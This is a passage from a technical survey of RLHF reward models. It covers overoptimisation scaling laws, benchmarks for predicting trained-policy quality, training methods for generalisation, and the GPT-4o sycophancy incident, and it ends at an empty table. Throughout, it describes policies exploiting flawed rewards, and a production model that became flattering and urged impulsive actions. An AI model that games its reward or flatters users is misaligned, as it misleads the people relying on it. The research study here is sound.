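Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this process with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, recording the gold score throughout.

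Their measure of distance, d, is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly overoptimisation cancels them. For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone, as log N − (N − 1)/N. With hypothetical values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the first formula gives:

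| N | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), which is 2.5 here, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they later tested it at N = 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data both raised the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no proxy did much better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping early would, and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so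 KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Because the gold score fell, the proxies must have had errors other than simple random noise, such as the rare but badly overrated responses in the earlier best-of-N example. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would not fall. If quality and noise had equal variance, for example, half of each gain in the proxy's score would be a gain in true quality.

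The study found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist overoptimisation about equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data. This is mildly encouraging for the value of tests, but all the proxies shared an architecture, a source of responses and a single, perfectly consistent labeller, whereas published reward models differ in all of these.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have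 made it worse.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A gold reward model may judge the resulting policies differently from people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had real users vote on trained policies. They also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to see which of its scores would have predicted those votes.

One part of the benchmark has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models. The other part has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, taken from existing tests of general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, a single language model wrote 32 responses and a program marked each one right or wrong. The reward model therefore has to find the right answers among similar-looking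 ones, as it does in training. In simulations of best-of-N on the coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as N grew, even though N never exceeded 32.

For the main experiment, the researchers took nine popular reward models that had scored well on the first RewardBench. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them to make its own preference pairs. The chosen response was the one it ranked highest, and the rejected one came from a random position in its ranking, the same position for every reward model. The researchers then trained the policy separately on each set of pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models without knowing which was which.

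| Reward model used in training | Change from the untrained policy's Arena score of 1178 |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

For four of the nine reward models, training produced a policy no better than the starting one. The 95% interval around each policy's score extends about 10 points either way. The best reward model added 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes against the starting policy. For comparison, without this training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was only 50 points ahead of the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest came last,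 and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these outcomes best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable prompts predicted them less well, and maths was the most informative of the five subjects. Among these strong models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcomes.

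The benchmark also measures how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models, but this score had almost no correlation with the outcome of RLHF. Frick and colleagues suggest that such rankings are too coarse a measure. The reliance on authorship that Verhoeven and colleagues found could also explain the result, because it would help a reward model rank the 20 models but not responses from a single policy.

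Frick and colleagues then divided the human votes by type of prompt, such as hard prompts, coding and maths. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of about 0.80. They argue that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. This is plausible, but nine policies are too few to establish it. If we treat the nine as a random sample, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 means very little. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and category, and the highest correlation among many tends to overstate how well that combination predicts.

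The predictor and the outcome were both votes by Chatbot Arena users, which probably also raised the correlation. Adjusting the outcome for style slightly lowered the correlations for the human-vote measures and did not change those for the correctness measures.

### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in selection and in training. For selection, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest for each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it picked.

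The factuality domain predicted the results best, and the maths domain was especially predictive of maths and coding results. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The results were different when the same model was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Weak reward models produced weaker policies. But when the reward model suited the policy, every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced a policy about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range made no visible difference.

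This levelling-off may partly result from how the researchers reported the results. For each reward model, they used the best checkpoint from several training runs with different settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak, so the comparison leaves out much of the damage overoptimisation can do. A developer who trains for longer, or who cannot tell when the peak has passed, might see bigger differences between reward models.

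Reward models did much worse when they did not match the policy, for example when they started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark failed to improve the policy at all, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained under a weaker KL penalty. Training the reward model only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, led to a smaller drop. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model rather than download the finished reward model.

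In the nine-model experiment, a shared origin was neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward model to improve the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama policy considerably, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did not. One difference from PPO is that these reward models scored a fixed set of responses before training began. Under PPO, the policy keeps changing and the reward model must score whatever it writes next, which gives a poorly matched reward model more chances to score responses badly.

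### How an accurate reward model can slow training down

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly.

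Take a prompt with three possible responses, and two reward models that both use the full range from 0 to 1:

| Response | Probability under the policy | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Muddled explanation | 70% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | One in a million | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks gibberish above the muddled explanation, so its accuracy is only two thirds. But the policy almost never writes gibberish, and learning depends on the gap between the scores of the two explanations, which is 0.02 for model 1 and 1.00 for model 2.

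In the simplest policy-gradient training, with no KL penalty, each step changes the balance between the two explanations in proportion to this gap. Raising the share of clear explanations from 30% to 90% therefore takes about 50 times as many steps with model 1. Rescaling both models to a common range does not help, because their ranges are already the same. An algorithm that rescales the scores separately for each prompt, as GRPO does, should reduce the problem, but it also magnifies noise when the scores are close.

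The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is about 0.00008 for model 1 and 0.21 for model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousandth as large, the minimum time is ten times as long. The theorem applies to ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps. Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can improve the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. They prove those two results only for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

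The example shows this dependence on the policy. If the policy wrote gibberish half the time and muddled explanations the other half, model 1 would quickly train it to stop writing gibberish, whereas model 2 would train it to write more. In best-of-N, by contrast, model 1 would always pick the best response in the sample. This helps explain why Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation for best-of-N and a weak one for PPO.

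To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied the share of the reward model's training prompts whose responses came from the policy itself. They also made a reward model with a perfect ranking but compressed scores:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
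|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, gains under learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

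The researchers note that the correlation changes with the set of reward models, so the negative result does not show that accuracy is harmful. The comparison includes the compressed model, which they designed to be accurate but slow to change the policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. True quality did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. High variance makes the policy change faster, and the reward model's accuracy determines whether those changes improve it.

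### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can also agree on a test's answers but use different criteria, which matters when the policy starts to write new kinds of response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written critiques. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

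The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic one has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bulleted lists instead of being sympathetic.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference pair, using the human critiques where they existed. Gemini then identified the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation covered them. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gives both the right verdict and a reason that matches the reference. On HelpSteer3, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, and its fidelity score was 44.5%. RRM-32B's figures were 59% and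 30.6%.

They also trained new judges from Qwen3 models, rewarding either the verdict alone or the verdict and the reason together. The second method is R-Align. Each judge then trained a policy that had averaged 53.9 on eight tests at the start:

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
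| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Across these judges and RRM-32B, the correlation with the policy's average was 0.947 for fidelity and 0.366 for accuracy. The pattern was similar on pairs from RewardBench 2 (0.924 and 0.382) and on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations (0.963 and 0.220).

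Most of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table alone, the correlation is about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, leaving out RRM-32B gives 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity, and about 0.65 for accuracy on both. Fidelity still predicts better, but by a much smaller margin. A test should catch a judge that ruins the policy, and RRM-32B's accuracy score did not reveal the problem, but it is only one such judge.

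The measure may give an advantage to judges that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, because that model both wrote most of the reference explanations and did the checking. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have more than one valid reason, though they argue that strong models mostly converge on the same one. A judge's written explanation may also differ from what produced its verdict. The measure can't be applied to scalar reward models, because they give no explanation to check.

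### Predicting personalised responses

Tests of individual taste face the same question, and the evidence is thinner. *Personalized RewardBench* compared its scores with the results of best-of-16 selection and PPO for six scalar reward models. The policy was a very small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model graded each response from 0 to 1 on how well it met the person's own criteria:

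| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (the untrained policy) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

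The paper describes its benchmark as a faithful predictor of these outcomes, mainly because it scored 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, a ranking that puts the best model first scores about 0.90 even if the other five are in reverse order. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first, but the one it ranked last came second in both settings. The ordinary rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37.

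Older personalised test sets did worse, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to distinguish any of these figures from chance. Testing each model on about a thousand pairs per subject gives a precise estimate of its accuracy, but the correlations are still calculated from only six models.

The PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society and culture. Training used no KL penalty, so some of these policies may have collapsed. Best-of-16 beat the untrained policy with all six reward models, but PPO with two of them made the policy clearly worse.

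### Two cases from production

Commercial developers combine several sources of reward, and the combination can go wrong even when each source passes its tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

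The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. These are the company's own early explanations and don't include an experiment that isolates each change, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings mattered compared with the other changes.

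OpenAI's failure to catch the problem is better documented. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later said it would add such a test and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

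This case shows a weakness in using short-term approval to validate a reward model. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, they will probably also favour the more agreeable model in an A/B test. The test then shares the reward's bias and cannot reveal it. Hiding the models' names from voters, as in the nine-model experiment, does not remove this problem.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a less harmful example of how a small preference in the reward can spread. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward it had designed for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

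To find the cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only to prompts that asked for the personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts that did not ask for it. Some of the model's responses then entered the data for later supervised training, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

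A test of the reward on Nerdy prompts could have found the preference for goblins, but it could not have shown that the policy would carry the habit over to other prompts. That depends on how both the reward and the policy generalise.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of reward models. The 113 models in the best-of-N study covered a wide range of scores, and a benchmark can easily separate terrible reward models from good ones. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine strong ones, and the judges in the R-Align study were all between 72.9% and 76.3% accurate on HelpSteer3. Correlations usually shrink when the candidates are this similar. A benchmark can therefore help developers reject bad reward models but give them almost no help in choosing among the best, which is the choice most of them face.

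The algorithm matters as well. Best-of-16 depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, and it stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of only 1.8. The DPO experiment also took the best of 16 responses, and accuracy was again a fairly good predictor. PPO can move much further from the starting policy, and its results depend on the KL penalty, the length of training and the choice of checkpoint. Malik and colleagues used a penalty and kept the best checkpoint, which would tend to hide differences between reward models, while *Personalized RewardBench* used no penalty, which would tend to exaggerate them.

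Each study also used its own starting policy. The PPO experiments with Tulu and the proof about reward variance both imply that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

The choice of outcome measure may matter most. The studies measured human votes, scores on maths and coding tests, grades from an AI judge, and the score of another reward model. These can move in opposite directions for the same policy. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy with the 8-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3, while its score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, rose from 72.8 to 84.3. Whether that reward model looks harmful or successful therefore depends on which of the two tests is used.

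The most relevant test for a developer uses the policy's own responses to the prompts planned for training. The developer can ask people to rank a sample of these responses, then measure the reward model's accuracy against those rankings and the spread of its scores. The best predictor that Razin and colleagues found combines these two measures, although they tested it on only a handful of reward models and after one pass of training. A short trial run, scored on several outcomes defined without the reward model, would then show problems that appear only once the policy starts to change.

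## Widening generalisation through data and training objectives

A developer whose reward model fails in a trial run can train it on better comparisons or change the training objective. The largest published gains come from better comparisons, although some of that improvement may be specific to the benchmarks.

### Curating 40 million preference pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It trained scalar reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss can't explain the models' high scores. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the data, creative writing 4% and role play less than 0.5%.

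The first stage of curation covered fewer than a million pairs, in eight rounds. Language models began by recording five things about each pair:

- the task category
- whether the preference is objective or a matter of taste
- how controversial it is
- the attributes that the user would want in a good response
- a guideline for judging this particular pair

Human annotators then labelled a small "gold" set. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.

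The gold pairs that the reward model got wrong, or was unsure about, determined which pairs the language models labelled next. A program searched the unlabelled data for pairs with similar prompts and similar recorded information. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice on a gold pair, the number of similar pairs retrieved is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

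A wrong answer added eight new pairs, a correct answer with confidence p = 0.6 added four, and a correct answer with p = 0.95 added one. Several language models then voted on each new pair, given up to eight similar gold pairs as examples.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. Language models judged only the pairs whose existing labels did not match the preferences of the best reward model from the first stage. To filter for consistency, the team also trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone. A pair passed if its original label matched this gold model's preference and either the best reward model's preference or the language models' judgment. For an experimental version called 40M, the team added the 14 million discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed.

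This filter can remove genuine disagreement along with mistakes. Someone with unusual tastes may produce labels that contradict the gold model, and the filter cannot distinguish them from errors. The annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs, followed the written guideline rather than their own taste, and discarded pairs they could not decide. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that this procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

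### Scores on seven benchmarks, and what produced them

The table compares two of the new models with the company's earlier reward model, which also uses Llama 3.1 8B, and with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model in the comparison. PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Earlier Skywork, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, Qwen3 0.6B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
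|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 95.1 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.1 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 60.3 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 75.4 | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 80.0 |
| Average | 70.1 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 85.8 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model averages slightly higher than the earlier 8-billion-parameter one, and the experimental 40M version averages 88.6. The base model still matters, since a reward model built on Qwen3 8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs averages only 79.3.

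The benchmarks cover new prompts, new responses and misleading style, but not new users. The new models also did well at selecting responses. On PPE's checkable questions, they picked better answers as the number of candidate responses grew, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports strong performance in RLHF, although the PPO results in *Personalized RewardBench* were much weaker.

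To separate the effects of data quantity and quality, the team used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small seed dataset alone. With curated pairs, the average score kept rising as the data grew. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

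Experiments on a single round of the first stage suggest that human annotation makes the curation more effective. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators improved it by 2.3. Language models that were shown similar gold examples improved the score by 0.9 points more than those without examples.

The annotators' resources made a large difference too:

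| What annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the recorded information about the pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, and reward models trained on these sets before the annotation already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation may therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to be noise. Human judgement alone doesn't explain the larger gain, because the annotators could also look things up and have a language model run code.

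### Preserving the base model's ability to write

Few developers can curate data on this scale, so others have tried to learn more from ordinary datasets. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that a scalar reward model starts training with random weights in its scoring layer, so early updates can distort features that the base model learned from a huge variety of text. Some of those features may be useless for the training pairs but necessary for unfamiliar ones.

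Their method, GRM, keeps the base model's original output layer beside the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the text, and training minimises

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and α sets the balance. In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss is

−log σ(β × log P(chosen response | prompt))

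where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. This loss is low when the model could still have written the chosen response, so training can't discard the features needed for writing.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested their accuracy on held-out pairs and on two other datasets:

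| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On both unfamiliar datasets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the standard model trained on ten times as many. These datasets test several shifts at once, since the prompts, responses and source of the labels all change. A reward model with a frozen base model, which keeps the features fixed, scored only about 64% on the familiar data, so the features have to change somewhat.

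The researchers also used GRM to optimise policies, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. In best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples, GRM built on Mistral 7B reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard reward model. Under PPO, the gold score soon began to fall with the standard models but kept rising with GRM. GRM still performed well when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels. These experiments used prompts from the same collection as the training data, so they test new responses but not new prompts.

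Preserving features could also preserve the values that a reward model inherits from its base model, as Christian and colleagues' results suggest.

### Learning attributes and preferences together

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GRM on new prompts. They trained reward models on Skywork's earlier dataset of about 80,000 pairs and took the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GRM's gold score fell as N grew in best-of-N selection but rose under PPO. With Mistral 7B, neither GRM nor a standard reward model showed clear overoptimisation.

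Their own method, SMORM, gives the reward model two scoring layers on shared hidden states. One learns from preference pairs. The other predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The loss is

preference loss + average squared error of the predicted attribute ratings

Comparisons sometimes can't show whether people prefer responses for their length or their correctness. Rating each attribute separately pushes the model to represent the two differently, provided that the ratings don't always rise and fall together. However, these ratings don't show how much people care about each attribute.

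SMORM's gold score rose throughout on the new prompts in both best-of-N and PPO. For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues used ratings only for responses that also appeared in the preference data, so the gain did not come from additional text, though the human ratings were still extra information. Training the preference and attribute models separately and averaging their scores worked under PPO, but in best-of-N it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak.

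With 400,000 preference pairs, the Gemma model scored 68.2 on RewardBench with standard training, 71.5 with the best version of GRM and 72.8 with SMORM. This evidence is harder to interpret because SMORM also trained on 240,000 responses with attribute ratings, which the other models did not receive. The attribute layer gained much more from joint training, with its score on Mistral 7B with 40,000 preference pairs rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench.

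Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. For every prompt and response,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

for some constants c and ε. They conclude that a high preference score guarantees a respectable average on the attributes. However, the proof assumes that the features are bounded, which means that for any fixed reward model, both scores are bounded too. A large enough ε would then satisfy the inequality even if the two scores were unrelated. The guarantee is useful only when ε is small, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

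### Separating the prompt's contribution from the response's

A reward model can also generalise badly because it makes little use of the prompt. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and then removed the first 90% of the conversation preceding each response. Accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5%. The remaining 10% may often have contained the user's latest request, so this doesn't show that the model didn't use the request itself. They also edited conversations so that a good response no longer fitted, and the reward model still scored it highly.

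Their remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards attention to the relevant parts of the conversation. Policies trained with the resulting reward model beat those trained with a standard one. On helpfulness prompts, for example, they won 38% of comparisons, lost 22% and tied the rest.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split the reward into two parts:

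r(x, y) = prompt-related reward(x, y) + prompt-free reward(y)

For a pair of responses, let d(x) be the gap between their scores when the prompt is x, and let f be the part of that gap that doesn't depend on the prompt. The method chooses f so that

average over prompts of σ(d(x) − f) = ½

Once f is subtracted, the remaining reward gap between the two responses averages zero across prompts. The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to have produced both responses. If two prompts are equally likely, and the original gap is 3 for one and 1 for the other, then f is 2 and the prompts contribute +1 and −1.

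The method updates the reward model mainly on pairs where f is small or negative, and returns the others to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. If the model has begun to favour long responses, pairs where the preferred response is the longer one tend to have a large f. Training then concentrates on pairs where the preferred response is the shorter one, which are the comparisons needed to separate length from quality.

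Mao and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.6 on RewardBench after standard training and 55.8 with their method. In another test, they added copies of prompts that asked for the longest or shortest possible response and reversed the preferences to match. The standard model's score fell from 52.0 to 46.4, while the model trained with their method scored 51.6.

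On 300,000 ordinary pairs, the method raised a Llama 3 8B reward model's RewardBench score from 72 to 82. But the initial score was low. FsfairX, a standard reward model built on the same base model with more data, scored 84.7 in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

Mao and colleagues trained their reward model on one dataset, SHP, and used it to rank a policy's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, so both the prompts and the responses were new to the reward model. After DPO on the best- and worst-ranked responses, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbot responses, was 40.6%. It was 30.5% with a standard reward model and 39.5% with RRM, an older method that adds constructed pairs to the data. Changing the data, as RRM does, therefore gave most of the same improvement.

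The decomposition has a weakness when responses are specific. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced both responses, the average covers that prompt alone, so f equals the whole gap and even a preference for the correct answer is classed as prompt-free. The method then favours pairs that are difficult for the model, which may account for some of its benefit. Comparing it with training that prioritises difficult pairs directly would test this.

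*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model's internal representation. It separates features that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as length and sycophancy, and bases the score only on the first group. The paper reports better policies in maths and dialogue.

### Reweighting comparisons by their effect on a bias

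The methods above rely on a general idea of what makes a reward model generalise. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues start from a measured bias and estimate which training pairs contribute to it. Their measure is called susceptibility:

susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

They calculate the susceptibility by sampling many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model, all of which still fit the training data fairly well. If the versions that do best on one pair tend to do worst on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more polished one, the susceptibility is positive. Giving that pair more weight should then raise the loss on those comparisons.

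The researchers choose how they want the benchmark losses to change and work backwards to a weight for each pair:

weight = 1 + α × (pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix × desired change)

The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest adjustment to the weights that should produce the desired change, and α sets its strength. The main target was a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. For the roughly 5% of pairs that received a negative weight, the researchers reversed the label and used the weight's absolute value. They then retrained the reward model, Gemma 2 9B, on about 74,500 reweighted Skywork pairs.

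| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
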